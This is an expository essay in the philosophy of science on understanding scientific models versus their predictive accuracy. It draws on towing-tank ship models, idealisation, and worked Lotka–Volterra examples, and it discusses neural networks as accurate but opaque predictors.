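# Understanding a Scientific Model and Its Relation to Predictive Accuracy

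## Models, targets and three questions about them

To understand a scientific model is to be able to work out from its structure how it behaves and why. Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match observations that were not used to build it. The two often go together, but a model can have either without the other. Ecology students learn to reason fluently with the Lotka–Volterra equations, a simple pair of equations for predators and prey that describes no actual population accurately. Some computer programs forecast very well, although the people who built them cannot explain how the programs produce their forecasts.

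In the broad sense used by philosophers of science, a model is any object that scientists study in place of something else. It may be a physical thing, a set of equations, a program or an imaginary situation. Its target is the part of the world that scientists use the model to learn about, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls the "target system". A target can be one particular thing, such as the economy of a given country, or a type of thing, such as the hydrogen atom.

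### A ship in a towing tank

In *Scientific Representation*, the philosophers Nguyen and Frigg describe a shipbuilder who has to fit an old ocean liner with a new engine. The engine must push the ship at a required speed, so she needs to know how much the water will resist. Guessing would be expensive, so she makes a hull of the same shape at a hundredth of the length, drags it through a long tank of water and measures the force. The small hull is the model and the liner is the target.

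Multiplying the measured force by 100 would give the wrong answer. William Froude, the British engineer who worked out the method in the nineteenth century, split a ship's resistance into two parts, the friction of water along the hull and the force that goes into making waves:

total resistance = frictional resistance + wave-making resistance

He found a formula for friction by dragging planks with different surfaces (varnish, paraffin wax, tin foil, bare wood) through a tank in Torquay. In it, friction equals the hull's wetted area, times the speed raised to the power 1.825, times a coefficient for the hull's roughness and length. The shipbuilder uses the formula to calculate the small hull's friction, then subtracts that from the force she measured to get the small hull's wave-making resistance.

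The shipbuilder uses two more rules to scale that remainder up to the liner. A ship and its scale model make the same pattern of waves only when the ratio of their speeds equals the square root of the ratio of their lengths, so a 1:100 model has to travel at a tenth of the liner's speed. At those matching speeds, their wave-making resistances are in the same ratio as the amounts of water they displace. Volume grows with the cube of length, so the liner's wave-making resistance is about a million times the model's. The shipbuilder then adds the liner's own friction, again calculated from the formula, to get her estimate.

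Other models have no physical parts. Nguyen and Frigg's second example is a stunt planner who must send a car across a half-open drawbridge. He imagines a perfect sphere that leaves a slope in a vacuum, with the Earth's gravity as the only force on it, and derives from Newton's laws the lowest speed at which the sphere clears the gap:

v = √( g · l · (1 − cos α) / sin 2α )

Here l is the length of the bridge, α the angle of its raised leaves and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a 60-metre bridge opened to 30 degrees, the result is about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres per hour.

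The planner's model treats the car as a sphere in a vacuum, although he knows that cars are not spheres and that there is air over the Thames. Such assumptions are idealisations, deliberate falsehoods that make a model easier to handle or understand. Other examples are frictionless planes in physics, perfectly informed buyers in economics and infinite populations in population biology. An idealisation differs from a mere omission. The model also leaves out the car's colour, but this introduces no falsehood, whereas assuming a vacuum does. The planner could correct that falsehood by adding air resistance to the equations and solving them again. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports arguments by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice that some distortions are so built into a model that removing them would dismantle it.

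### Three relations

The towing tank example involves a person, a model, a target and some measurements of the target. People who call a model "good" may be referring to any of several relations among these.

One question is about the relation between the person and the model, in this case whether the shipbuilder understands her small hull. She does if she can explain why its resistance rises as she increases the speed, or work out what a longer bow would change. A technician who follows Froude's procedure from a printed sheet could get the same figure for the liner without being able to do either. The answer doesn't depend on the liner, since the shipbuilder would understand the small hull just as well if the liner no longer existed.

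Another relation holds between the model's outputs and data. To find out whether the estimate was accurate, somebody has to measure the liner's resistance at sea and compare. This tests the small hull together with Froude's rules, because the hull alone yields no figure for the liner. The measurement should be new, because a curve with enough adjustable parts can pass through ten measured points and then miss the eleventh badly. Its bends follow the errors in the measurements as well as the trend behind them, which statisticians call overfitting. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) treats overfitting as the key to why a theory seems to earn more credit for predicting a new observation than for fitting an old one. It tentatively proposes that fitting old observations is a faulty method only where scientists fail to guard against overfitting. The philosopher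 Malcolm Forster counts predictive accuracy among the things that science has actually achieved. He explains it partly by scientists' common habit of accepting a somewhat worse fit to existing data in exchange for a simpler curve, which tends to predict new data better. He also notes that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's well-known argument for this trade covers only interpolation, that is, new observations from within the range of the old ones.

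The relation between a model and its target is harder to describe because it involves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the model represents the target at all, and the other is in which respects it does so correctly. Nguyen and Frigg imagine a shipbuilder who has no plans of the liner and uses an empty barrel as her model. When she sees the ship, she realises that the barrel has entirely the wrong shape. The barrel was still a model of that ship, though a bad one, because it could not have misrepresented the ship without representing it. Correctness also comes in degrees and depends on the model's purpose. An error of five millimetres is negligible in an architect's model of a house but absurd in a chemist's model of a molecule.

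Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Ptolemy's ancient model of the heavens, which puts the Earth at the centre, gives roughly the right positions for the planets in the night sky but is wrong about what orbits what. The historian Thomas Kuhn pointed out that navigators and surveyors can still use it. A student of astronomy can understand its geometry completely while rejecting it as an account of the solar system. Some models have no target. Population biologists, for example, have modelled populations with four sexes to see how they would develop. A student can understand or misunderstand such a model, but there are no observations for it to match.

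Nguyen and Frigg use "accurate" for a model that represents its target correctly. Predictive accuracy is narrower because it concerns only the model's outputs. It needs its own name because a model can predict well while misrepresenting its target, as Ptolemy's did.

### Understanding, and how it differs from knowing facts

A person can know that it is raining by looking out of the window, without knowing what rain is or when it will stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses this case to show that a piece of knowledge can be easy to acquire and unconnected to other knowledge. Understanding usually takes more work, and its objects have parts that bear on one another, so a student can memorise many facts from a textbook and understand very little. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen, and can anticipate which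 other parts a change in one part will affect. The feeling of understanding is not a reliable sign of this ability. People commonly believe that they know how pedals drive a bicycle or how a helicopter gets its lift, but the psychologist Frank Keil has found that they are often badly wrong.

Philosophers distinguish two sorts of understanding that matter for models. One is explanatory understanding, a grasp of why something happens. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm sets out the view, which has roots in Aristotle, that a person who goes from knowing that an eclipse occurred to understanding why it occurred comes to know its cause. Duncan Pritchard doubts that knowing the cause is enough. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause, but will want to keep asking until she sees how the moon's pull makes the sea rise and fall.

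Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a whole subject relate to one another. It is called objectual because the subject is the object of the verb, as when people say they understand politics or the American Civil War. Grimm, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, suggests thinking of what is understood as a system or structure whose parts depend on one another. Philosophers dispute whether this is a separate kind of understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that explanation cannot account for all of it. Khalifa (2013) argues in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?* that Kvanvig fails to establish this, and offers a way to reduce objectual understanding to explanatory understanding.

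The shipbuilder needs both. She may want an explanation of why the small hull's resistance rises so steeply at high speed. She may also want to see how friction, waves, speed and displacement fit together in Froude's method, so that she can tell which steps would change if the hull were rougher or the tank held oil. If Khalifa is right, having enough explanations of the first kind amounts to having this broader understanding. For a model, the two differ little in any case, because a good explanation of its behaviour cites the same dependencies that make up its structure.

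John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding, which is the thing a person understands, from its vehicle, which is the representation through which she understands it. Someone reading a map of Midtown Manhattan normally uses it as a vehicle for understanding the streets, but she could also make the map her object and study how its colours and typefaces work. Similarly, a scientist who understands a model has the model as her object, while a scientist who understands with a model uses it as a vehicle for understanding its target. Studying the representation itself is a little odd for map readers but routine for modellers, who, as Nguyen and Frigg observe, spend much of their time finding out what is true in the model.

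### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) recommends viewing modern networks as compositions of simple mathematical operations, although their name recalls the brain. Suppose a shipyard wants a network that estimates a hull's resistance from its length, width, displacement and speed, without tank tests or Froude's method.

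The network consists of units arranged in layers. The four measurements enter at the input layer, the estimate comes out at the output layer, and one or more hidden layers lie between them. Each unit in a hidden layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. It then passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

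relu(x) = max(0, x)

Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, write the whole step as a single formula. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the incoming numbers, w₁, w₂ and so on the weights, and b the bias, the unit's output is

relu(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

If a unit has weights 2 and −1 and bias −3, inputs 4 and 1 give the sum 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, and the unit outputs 4. Inputs 1 and 2 give 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, and the unit outputs 0. Its activation function replaces negative sums with 0, which creates a bend at zero. Without an activation function, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the network could not represent curves or bends.

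The shipyard's engineers choose the architecture, which is the number of units, their arrangement and the activation function. They don't choose the weights, which are learned from training data, in this case records of past towing tests that pair each hull's measurements with the resistance it met. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual procedure in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The network starts from initial weights, and a loss function measures how far its estimates are from the recorded values, for instance by squaring the differences. A learning algorithm, usually some version of gradient descent, then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

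A low loss on the training data could result from overfitting, so the engineers hold back some records and test the network on them. This is how machine learning researchers measure predictive accuracy. If the result is poor, the engineers typically change the architecture or the training settings and start again. If they do this many times with the same test set, their choices gradually become fitted to it, so careful researchers keep another set for the final check.

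After training, the weights stay fixed and the network computes a single mapping from inputs to outputs, called its trained function. Machine-learning researchers often call this "the model". Stein and Raidl use "prediction function" instead, because readers could confuse "the model" with a scientific model that represents some system.

Suppose the shipyard's network predicts resistance to within two per cent of the measured value on every held-out hull. The engineers then have good evidence that it is accurate on hulls like those in the records. They can also read every weight and repeat every multiplication by hand. But they may still be unable to explain why the estimate rises sharply for certain long, narrow hulls, and they may not know whether anything in the hidden layers corresponds to Froude's division between friction and waves. Nobody trained the network to find that division. Donner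 and colleagues warn that a network has no built-in ability to detect features that people have named beforehand; it finds patterns in data, and people may afterwards recognise some of them as features.

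## Studying a model before comparing it with the world

Many theoretical papers begin by describing an imaginary system. *Models and Fictions in Science* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) gives as examples a population of self-replicating molecules, a three-layer neural network and a collection of agents who meet at random and play a game. Scientists work out how the imaginary system behaves and only later, if at all, ask whether anything real behaves like it. Philosophers call this indirect representation, because scientists learn about the world through a simpler system they invented. If this account is correct, scientists can understand a model before they know whether it predicts anything.

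### Giere's triangle

Godfrey-Smith adapts a diagram that the philosopher Ronald Giere published in 1988, a triangle with the model system at the top. Scientists specify the model system in words, equations or some other medium, and can then analyse it and argue about it. Once they understand it, they can compare it with various targets and look for similarities. Since they understand the model before they compare it with anything, understanding it cannot consist in the comparison turning out well. Giere meant the diagram to cover all theoretical science, but Godfrey-Smith applies it to only one style of work and counts Darwin's *Origin of Species* as an example of another.

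People use the word "model" both for a description and for the system it specifies. Weisberg (2004), in *Who is a Modeler?*, distinguishes the two. A set of equations describes a mathematical model roughly as a blueprint describes the small aeroplane that engineers test in a wind tunnel. A description can fit more than one model, and there can be several ways to describe the same model.

Sometimes scientists can specify a system but cannot work out by hand what it would do, so they use a computer. Godfrey-Smith regards a simulation as an aid to the imagination, used to find out the consequences of an imagined set-up. A mathematician who later solves the same problem with algebra is using a different method but may be studying the same object.

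Any two things are similar in some respect, so a scientist who compares a model with a target has to say which respects matter and how close the match should be. Giere called such a statement a theoretical hypothesis. Toon (2012), in *Similarity and Scientific Representation*, quotes Giere's example that the positions and velocities of the Earth and the Moon are very close to those of two particles in a Newtonian model with an inverse-square force. An astronomer could discover that this hypothesis was false without learning anything new about the two particles, because their orbits follow from the model's equations.

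Scientists can also agree about a model but disagree about how it relates to its target. *Folk Psychology as a Model* (Godfrey-Smith 2005) describes two scientists who use the same model for the same target. One treats it as a device for turning inputs into predictions, and the other treats it as a faithful map of the target's inner workings. Godfrey-Smith calls these different construals of the model. Weisberg distinguishes two standards that a construal may include. One concerns only the model's outputs. For example, a biologist might accept a predator-prey model only if it gives each population to within ten animals. The other concerns whether the model gives the right outputs for the right reasons, meaning that its internal structure matches the causes at work in the target. Users of a model may therefore differ in whether they require predictive accuracy and how much they require.

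### Volterra's fish and Mendeleev's cards

Some theorists describe the world directly, without studying a model first. Weisberg's example is the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, who discovered the periodic table. Weisberg contrasts him with the mathematician Vito Volterra, who explained a puzzling change in the fish of the Adriatic by studying two imaginary populations (the Lotka–Volterra model). Mendeleev wrote the names and properties of the elements on cards and put them in order of atomic weight. He then broke the sequence into rows so that chemically similar elements shared a column. This left gaps, and he predicted the properties of the elements that would fill them. For the gap after aluminium in its column, he predicted an atomic weight of 68 and a specific gravity of 6.0. Chemists discovered the missing element, gallium, in 1875 and measured 69.9 and 5.96.

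Mendeleev ignored most of what chemists knew about the elements, such as their colour and how well they conduct electricity, but everything in his table described real elements. Volterra's equations described populations he had made up, and he could learn about the Adriatic from them only to the extent that they resembled the real ones there. Mendeleev's success shows that accurate prediction doesn't require a model in this sense.

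Weisberg argues that a theorist who is still analysing a model doesn't yet know how similar it is to anything real, so her analysis cannot be an approximate description of the target. Once she has found the model similar to the target, somebody may recast her equations as a description of the target, but that would be a reconstruction of her work after the fact. This is his reply to a sceptic who might say that Volterra was simply describing real fish approximately, and that the imaginary populations are unnecessary.

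### Hughes's three steps

*Models and Representation* (1997), by the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes, divides modelling in physics into denotation, demonstration and interpretation. In denotation, physicists let parts of the model stand for parts of the world. In demonstration, they use the model's internal workings to derive a result. In interpretation, they read that result as a claim about those parts of the world.

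One of Hughes's examples is a proof by Galileo about a body that starts from rest and gains speed steadily. Galileo claimed that it covers the same distance as a body that moves for the same time at half the first body's final speed. He drew a vertical line for the time, and horizontal lines across from it for the speed at each moment. The speeds of the accelerating body fill a right-angled triangle, and those of the steady body fill a rectangle of the same height and half the width. If the final speed is v and the time is t, the areas are

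triangle = ½ · v · t

rectangle = (v / 2) · t

and these are equal. Galileo's result follows when the areas are taken as distances.

Letting the lines stand for time and speed is denotation, showing that the two areas are equal is demonstration, and taking the areas as distances is interpretation. The demonstration uses only geometry, so a student can check it without an experiment, and the areas would be equal even if nothing had ever gained speed steadily.

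A modeller can therefore be wrong about the model itself or about how well it matches the world. If the stunt planner from the previous section made a mistake in his algebra, he would be wrong about his sphere. If his algebra was right but the car landed in the Thames because of air resistance, he would be right about the sphere and wrong about the car. Someone who only watched the car fall couldn't tell which mistake he had made.

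Hughes's account starts with denotation, so the target is present from the beginning, whereas Godfrey-Smith allows it to come in last. Toon uses an example that shows why denotation matters when comparing a model with the world. A car buyer inspects one car to learn about another from the same production line. She uses specific similarities for a definite purpose, which is roughly what Giere asked for, but neither car stands for the other or is a model of it.

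### What a modeller studies when there is no physical model

The shipbuilder can test her model in a tank of water. The stunt planner has no actual sphere or vacuum to test, but he can still be right or wrong about how fast his sphere must go to clear the gap. Philosophers disagree about what a claim like his describes.

Godfrey-Smith begins with how modellers talk. They treat the sphere as an imaginary physical thing that would have a weight and a position if it existed. This makes the comparison with the target easy to understand, because the planner can compare the sphere's speed with the car's, as readers of *Animal Farm* compare the animals' revolution with the Russian one. On this view, a claim about the model is true if things would happen that way in the imagined situation, given the planner's assumptions. Somebody picturing it that way isn't enough to make it true. Scientists investigate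 these imaginary systems together, and one may discover a property that another had denied.

The difficulty is that the sphere does not exist. Godfrey-Smith thinks this way of talking serves scientists well but is doubtful as an account of what exists. Roman Frigg tries to do without the sphere by comparing properties instead of objects. In the planner's story, the sphere has a certain speed, and he can compare that speed with the car's even though no sphere ever had it. Godfrey-Smith is not convinced this helps, because he finds properties that nothing has about as puzzling as objects that do not exist. He also considers treating the planner's claim as a conditional: if there were such a sphere, it would clear the gap at that speed.

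Conditionals are harder to use when a model describes something impossible. Biologists often suppose an infinite population whose members mate at random. If a given member has the same chance p of mating with each of the others, those chances must add up to 1. But infinitely many copies of p add up to infinity if p is greater than zero, and to zero if p is zero. No such population could exist, so it is unclear what a claim about how it would behave means. Biologists could suppose a very large finite population instead, but then some of their other assumptions would no longer hold exactly.

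Some philosophers identify a model with a mathematical structure, which is a set of objects with relations defined on them. The planner's model would then be something like a set of functions from times to positions, and his claim would be true because it follows mathematically. On this view, truths about models are no stranger than truths about numbers. The view also handles the infinite population better, since the biologists' equations can be consistent even if the population they describe in words is not. However, a function has no weight or speed, so the planner can't compare its speed with the car's. He has to map numbers in the structure to features of the car, and the two can be similar only in pattern. Godfrey-Smith adds that the approach works only where the scientists' description specifies a definite structure, which a verbal sketch of a mechanism may not do.

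Tarja Knuuttila takes models to be artefacts that people make and use to learn. In *Models and Representation*, Frigg and Nguyen (2017) report her view that models are valuable for more than what they represent. If she is right, the planner's model is just the equation he wrote down and his ways of using it. It is then natural to say that a claim about the model is true if using the equation correctly gives the claimed result. But "correctly" needs explaining, and the obvious explanation is that the planner must follow the rules of mathematics, which brings back part of the previous answer.

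Treating models as artefacts usefully draws attention to the medium. Suppose one biologist describes some predators with algebra and another describes the same predators with a computer program. Godfrey-Smith could call these two descriptions of one model, while Knuuttila would probably call them two different tools. The difference matters for understanding, because a person may be able to follow the algebra but not the program. The two views may be compatible, since *Representation and Artefactualism* incorporates several of the artefact view's insights into an account on which models do represent their targets.

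### Is there a separate object at all?

According to each of these answers, the planner is studying something other than the car. Arnon Levy and Adam Toon hold instead that modellers play a game of make-believe about the real target. The planner imagines that the actual car is a perfect sphere in a vacuum, and a claim "about the model" is true if his assumptions require him to imagine it about the car.

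This removes the need for non-existent spheres and immediately explains why the derivation is relevant to the car. It also gives the planner a good reason to idealise, since he can find out whether air makes a difference by imagining it away. Levy has a practical worry too, that people who treat the model as a thing in its own right may mistake progress with the model for progress with the target. *Modelling as Indirect Representation?* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2016) mentions this among the criticisms of indirect modelling.

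Models without targets are a hard test for this view. The biologist Ronald Fisher held that the way to understand why sexual reproduction always involves two sexes is to work out what a population with three would be like. No such population exists to imagine things about. Weisberg's other examples are perpetual motion machines and cyclohexatriene, a hypothetical relative of benzene that lacks its special stability. He argues that by working out how such things would behave, scientists can see why they do not exist and so better understand what does exist.

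Toon discusses a related case, the mechanical models that nineteenth-century physicists made of the ether, the medium in which they believed light travelled. Even if there is no ether, Toon says, these models represent it as being a certain way, for instance at rest, much as a picture of a vampire represents him as having long fangs. He uses this to argue against similarity accounts, because a model cannot be similar to something that does not exist. But the case also looks awkward for the view that models are make-believe about real targets. There was no ether to imagine things about, so the physicists were exploring the content of what they imagined, which is very close to Godfrey-Smith's imaginary system. The physicists did believe that they had a target, however, whereas a biologist who models three sexes knows that she has none.

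Godfrey-Smith accepts that Levy's description fits some modelling, but he thinks that in other cases modellers use one imaginary system to deal with many real ones. For example, biologists describe an idealised population exactly, then combine what they know about it with local facts about each real population. It would be arbitrary to pick one of these real populations as the one the idealised case is about. This seems right, and it suggests that Levy and Toon have described only one way of modelling.

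People can understand a model without knowing how well it fits the world. A planner who treats a car as a sphere can correctly work out what follows, even if cars turn out to behave quite differently. He then understands a set of assumptions and their consequences, whether or not philosophers call that an object.

### Modelling that starts from data

A different objection concerns the order of the stages. In *Model-Based Theorising in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Irvine (2016) argues that some modellers start with a target and data in mind. For example, neuroscientists who study decisions might begin with an experiment in which people watch moving dots and choose which of two directions most of the dots are moving in. They then borrow a computational template, a ready-made set of equations or methods, from a field such as statistics, economics or machine learning.

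One such template is reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its choices based on the rewards it gets. A central quantity is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent expected and the one it received. One reason neuroscientists chose this template is that the activity of certain dopamine neurons in simple conditioning tasks corresponds to this error. They adapt the equations to what they know about the brain, test how well the model predicts a subject's next choice from earlier ones, compare its quantities with recorded brain activity, and revise the model. Irvine concludes that such a model represents its target directly, if only partially and tentatively at first.

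The history of Weisberg's main example is also more complicated than he suggests. Knuuttila and Loettgers argue that Volterra set out to isolate the essential components of real fisheries, so he was thinking about the target early on. Alfred Lotka, who arrived at the same equations, started from a general template and applied it to both chemical and biological systems. Knuuttila and Loettgers also point out that Weisberg's 2013 book no longer contrasts Volterra with Mendeleev. Their own history may deserve some caution too, since in *Contrasting Cases* they ask whether philosophers shape such case studies to suit the positions they are defending.

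The towing tank is a simpler counterexample. The shipbuilder already had the liner as her target when she made the model hull, and she matched the hull to the liner before towing it.

These cases refute the claim that modellers always leave the target until last, but not the claim that a model can be studied by itself. In the neuroscientists' case, Irvine says that others could borrow the templates partly because their developers had already worked out the general principles. The equations had therefore been studied on their own, but earlier and in another field.

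By contrast, gradient descent fits the weights of the shipyard's neural network to the towing records from the start, before anyone has worked out how the trained function behaves. The engineers find out how well the network predicts before they understand it, and they may never understand it.

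## What a person who understands a model can do

Suppose the shipyard's engineers say they understand their neural network, and a colleague wants to check. She could describe a hull the network has never processed and ask them roughly what it will estimate, and why, before anyone runs it. She would learn more from this than from asking whether they feel they understand the network, because that feeling is unreliable, or from asking them to get an estimate out of it, which they could do as soon as it was trained.

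The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed a test of this kind for scientific theories in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). By this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations. A qualitative consequence is one like "the pressure will rise", with no figure attached. One of de Regt's examples is the kinetic theory, in which a gas consists of many molecules in constant motion. If someone heats a sealed container of gas, a physicist can reason, without solving an equation, that the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise.

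*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) describes intelligibility as the value that scientists place on the qualities that make a theory easier to use. Those qualities depend on the user's skills. Many scientists find a theory easier to use if they can picture what it describes, while others might prefer convenient algebra. On this account, scientists need intelligible theories because a theory does not determine how to build a model from it. They have to decide which idealisations and approximations to make, and a person who cannot see roughly what follows from the theory will struggle to make those decisions well.

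Meeting the criterion is sufficient but not necessary for a theory to be intelligible to a physicist. One who fails may still understand the theory but need to work on paper. The criterion hardly applies in some fields. Biologists, for example, owe much of their understanding of animal behaviour to natural history, which involves few exact calculations to skip. De Regt and colleagues therefore expect some disciplines to need their own criteria.

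Neuroscientists have many models but no basic theories comparable to Newton's mechanics, so a criterion for theories does not help them much. *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?* (Kostić and Khalifa, 2025) suggests replacing "theory" with "representation" in the criterion so that it covers models too. One of its examples is a network that Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz used in 1998 to represent the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*. The nodes stand for neurons and the edges for connections between them. Watts and Strogatz compared this network with two other kinds. In a regular network, nodes form tight clusters with their neighbours, but a signal needs many steps to cross the network. In a random network, the paths are short but there is little clustering. The worm's network is a "small world", with tight clusters and a few long-range shortcuts between them.

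A scientist can compare these networks by imagining something that spreads from node to node. It crosses a regular network slowly because it must take many steps, and Kostić and Khalifa say that the lack of clusters hampers it in a random one. In a small-world network, it moves quickly within each cluster and takes shortcuts to the others. The scientist can conclude, without calculating anything, that the worm's nervous system would pass on information less efficiently if it were regular or random. The same reasoning would work equally well if the nodes were people and the thing spreading was a disease. Because this reasoning is imprecise, scientists often go on to write equations for the spreading.

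De Regt and colleagues adopted the broader wording after comparing nine disciplines, from theoretical physics to psychology. They would make the same change to de Regt's separate criterion for understanding phenomena, which also requires an explanation that fits the evidence.

### Poisoning predators and prey

The Lotka–Volterra model is small enough to show what passing such a test involves. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators. The model consists of two equations for how fast these numbers change:

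dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = eaxy − my

Without predators, the prey multiply at rate r. Predators catch prey at a rate proportional to both populations, since more of either means more encounters, and the constant a measures how good the predators are at catching them. Each prey eaten adds e new predators on average, and predators die at rate m.

At equilibrium neither number changes. The predators' equation gives no change when eax = m, and the prey's equation gives no change when r = ay, so

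x* = m/(ea)

y* = r/a

With r = 1, a = 0.1, e = 0.1 and m = 0.5, that makes 50 prey and 10 predators.

Spraying a poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 would increase the number of prey at equilibrium, though a natural guess is that both populations would fall. In the equations, the poison lowers the prey's growth rate from 1 to 0.8 and raises the predators' death rate from 0.5 to 0.7. The new equilibrium is 0.7/0.01 = 70 prey and 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators.

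The explanation is in the predators' equation. Their numbers hold steady only when births match deaths, and births depend on how much each predator eats. The poison adds deaths, so each predator has to eat more to keep the population steady, which requires more prey. While there are fewer than 70 prey, the predators decline, which eventually lets the prey increase. The number of predators depends on the prey's equation. Poisoned prey multiply more slowly, so eight predators are enough to eat the surplus, where it used to take ten.

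The natural guess is correct for a short time. When the spraying starts, with 50 prey and 10 predators, the prey add 0.8 × 50 = 40 per unit of time and lose 0.1 × 50 × 10 = 50 to predators, so they decline. The predators decline too, and once there are fewer than eight, the prey begin to recover. In this model the two populations cycle indefinitely, and here the prey range between about 45 and 102.

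Their averages over a full cycle are still exactly 70 and 8, because each population ends the cycle at the size it started. Dividing the prey's equation by x gives their growth rate per head, r − ay. This rate must average zero over the cycle for the prey to return to their starting number, so y must average r/a. The same argument applied to the predators' equation gives the average for x.

Someone who has followed this can answer other questions about the model almost at once:

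| Change to the model | Average prey | Average predators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 |
| Poison kills both species at rate 0.2 | 70 | 8 |
| Poison kills only predators | 70 | 10 |
| Poison kills only prey | 50 | 8 |
| Extra food raises the prey's growth rate to 1.5 | 50 | 15 |

Several of these results are surprising. A poison that kills only predators doesn't change their average number, and feeding the prey produces more predators but no more prey. A person who understands the model can also see when the pattern no longer holds. A poison that killed both species at a rate above 1 would kill prey faster than they breed, and both populations would die out.

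A person can learn how the Lotka–Volterra model behaves without counting any animals. *When scientists play* (Hangleiter, 2014) includes it among examples of toy models, which are highly idealised and simple enough to solve exactly. Scientists use such models with little regard for data. They change the assumptions and parameters to find out qualitatively how the model behaves, rather than to forecast the numbers in a particular place.

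A student who says that spraying will increase the prey population can be right about the model and wrong about a real orchard, perhaps because the predators there have other things to eat. A farmer might correctly predict from years of experience that spraying will reduce the pests, without having seen the equations. A teacher can mark the student's answer about the model using only the equations, but someone has to count insects in the orchard to check a forecast about it.

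### Questions, changes and gears

De Regt's criterion has several rivals. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that understanding something means being able to answer what-if questions about it correctly. In their view, these include questions like those in the table, and understanding comes in degrees because one person may be able to answer more of them than another. They are mainly interested in what scientists learn about the world from models, but their idea applies even more easily to the model itself, because its equations determine the right answers.

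Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test, unlike de Regt's, allows exact calculation. They treat equations and diagrams on paper as part of what a modeller thinks with, so a student who needs five lines of algebra to find that the prey population will rise still counts as understanding the model. This seems fairer to the student. But the test may also count someone who types each question into a computer program and reads out the answer. That person would give the same answers as the student, with more precision, but couldn't say why any of them is true.

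According to Daniel Wilkenfeld, someone understands a thing if she has a mental representation of it that she could modify in small ways to draw useful inferences about the thing or manipulate it successfully. How useful the modified representations have to be depends on the context, so a first-year student and a professor of ecology can both count as understanding the predator-prey model in their own settings.

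For instance, somebody might object that real prey run out of space. A student who understands the model can add crowding by replacing rx with rx(1 − x/K), where K is the number of prey the habitat can hold. This leaves the predators' equation unchanged, and that equation alone determines the equilibrium number of prey, so that number is still 50 without the poison and 70 with it. Only the equilibrium number of predators needs recalculating. If K is 200, it is 7.5 without the poison and 4.5 with it. A student who had only memorised the table could not answer the objection.

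Valentine, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes a related idea in *Gears in understanding* (2017), using the example of a closed box with a gear sticking out at each end. When someone turns the left gear anticlockwise, an observer can't tell which way the right gear will turn. If she opens the box and sees the row of gears inside, only one direction is possible. If a friend who has looked inside reports the other direction, either he is wrong or she has misread the gears, however many people agree with him.

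Valentine offers three tests of how "gears-like" a model is. The first is how much a person could infer, and how precisely, if one of the model's predictions failed. The second is how incoherent it would be to suppose that the model is accurate but one of its variables has a different value. The third is whether the person could work out the value of a variable she had forgotten. LessWrong's *Gears-Level* calls a gears-like model "well-constrained".

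Schoolchildren adding 25 and 18 learn to write a small 1 above the tens column. A pupil may do this only because the teacher said so, and still get 43 every time. If he forgot the rule, he couldn't reconstruct it. A pupil who knows that 5 and 8 make one ten and three ones would see that the extra ten must be added to the other tens, and would come up with something equivalent to carrying. Both pupils get the same sums right, so ordinary sums would not distinguish them.

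The predator-prey model does well on these tests when the person using it understands it. She cannot coherently suppose that the prey average 60 while e, a and m keep their values. If she forgot the formula for y*, she could recover it by working out when the prey's growth equals what the predators eat. If a programmer simulated the poison and reported an average of 50 prey and 8 predators, she could tell at once that something was wrong. Those are the figures for a poison that kills only prey, so she could guess that he forgot to add it to the predators' equation.

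Valentine describes being made of gears as a property of the model, separate from its accuracy, just as an accurate road map can be hard to use because its lines are smudged. The example of the pupils suggests that the property also depends on the user, because both pupils follow the same method of addition but only one could rebuild it. In this respect Valentine's tests resemble de Regt's criterion, which also depends on who is using the theory or model.

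### Running a model and anticipating it

Stars can take millions or billions of years to evolve, so astrophysicists often simulate changes they cannot watch. De Regt and colleagues point out that a simulation can be so complicated that it is hard to see how a given assumption shaped the result. In 2024 Daniel Price and colleagues simulated a star being torn apart after coming too close to a massive black hole, and a bubble of gas formed around what was left. Anyone with the program and a powerful enough computer could reproduce the bubble, but to understand the simulation they would have to see how the bubble results from what the modellers assumed about the star, the gas and gravity. Some astrophysicists do this by picturing the system as it evolves, and others prefer a mathematical derivation.

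Running a model takes much less understanding than predicting its output. The engineers at the shipyard can run their network on any hull, but they may not be able to say beforehand whether a longer bow would raise or lower its estimate.

Running a model can help people learn to anticipate its results, though. In finite element analysis, a computer calculates the stress in each small piece of a structure and can colour the results so that the dangerous areas stand out. The engineer can then reason qualitatively about where the structure is weak.

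Johannes Lenhard argues that practice of this kind can replace insight altogether. *Surprised by a Nanowire* (2006) discusses a simulation in which the physicist Uzi Landman and his colleagues pressed a nickel tip into a gold surface and pulled it away. They were surprised to see a thin wire of gold atoms form between the two. Experiments later showed the same effect. The physicists knew the basic laws in the program but could not foresee the wire from them. Lenhard argues that by running a simulation repeatedly with different settings and looking at pictures of the results, scientists can get a feeling for how it behaves and learn to control the phenomenon, even if the model stays opaque to them. He calls this a pragmatic kind of understanding.

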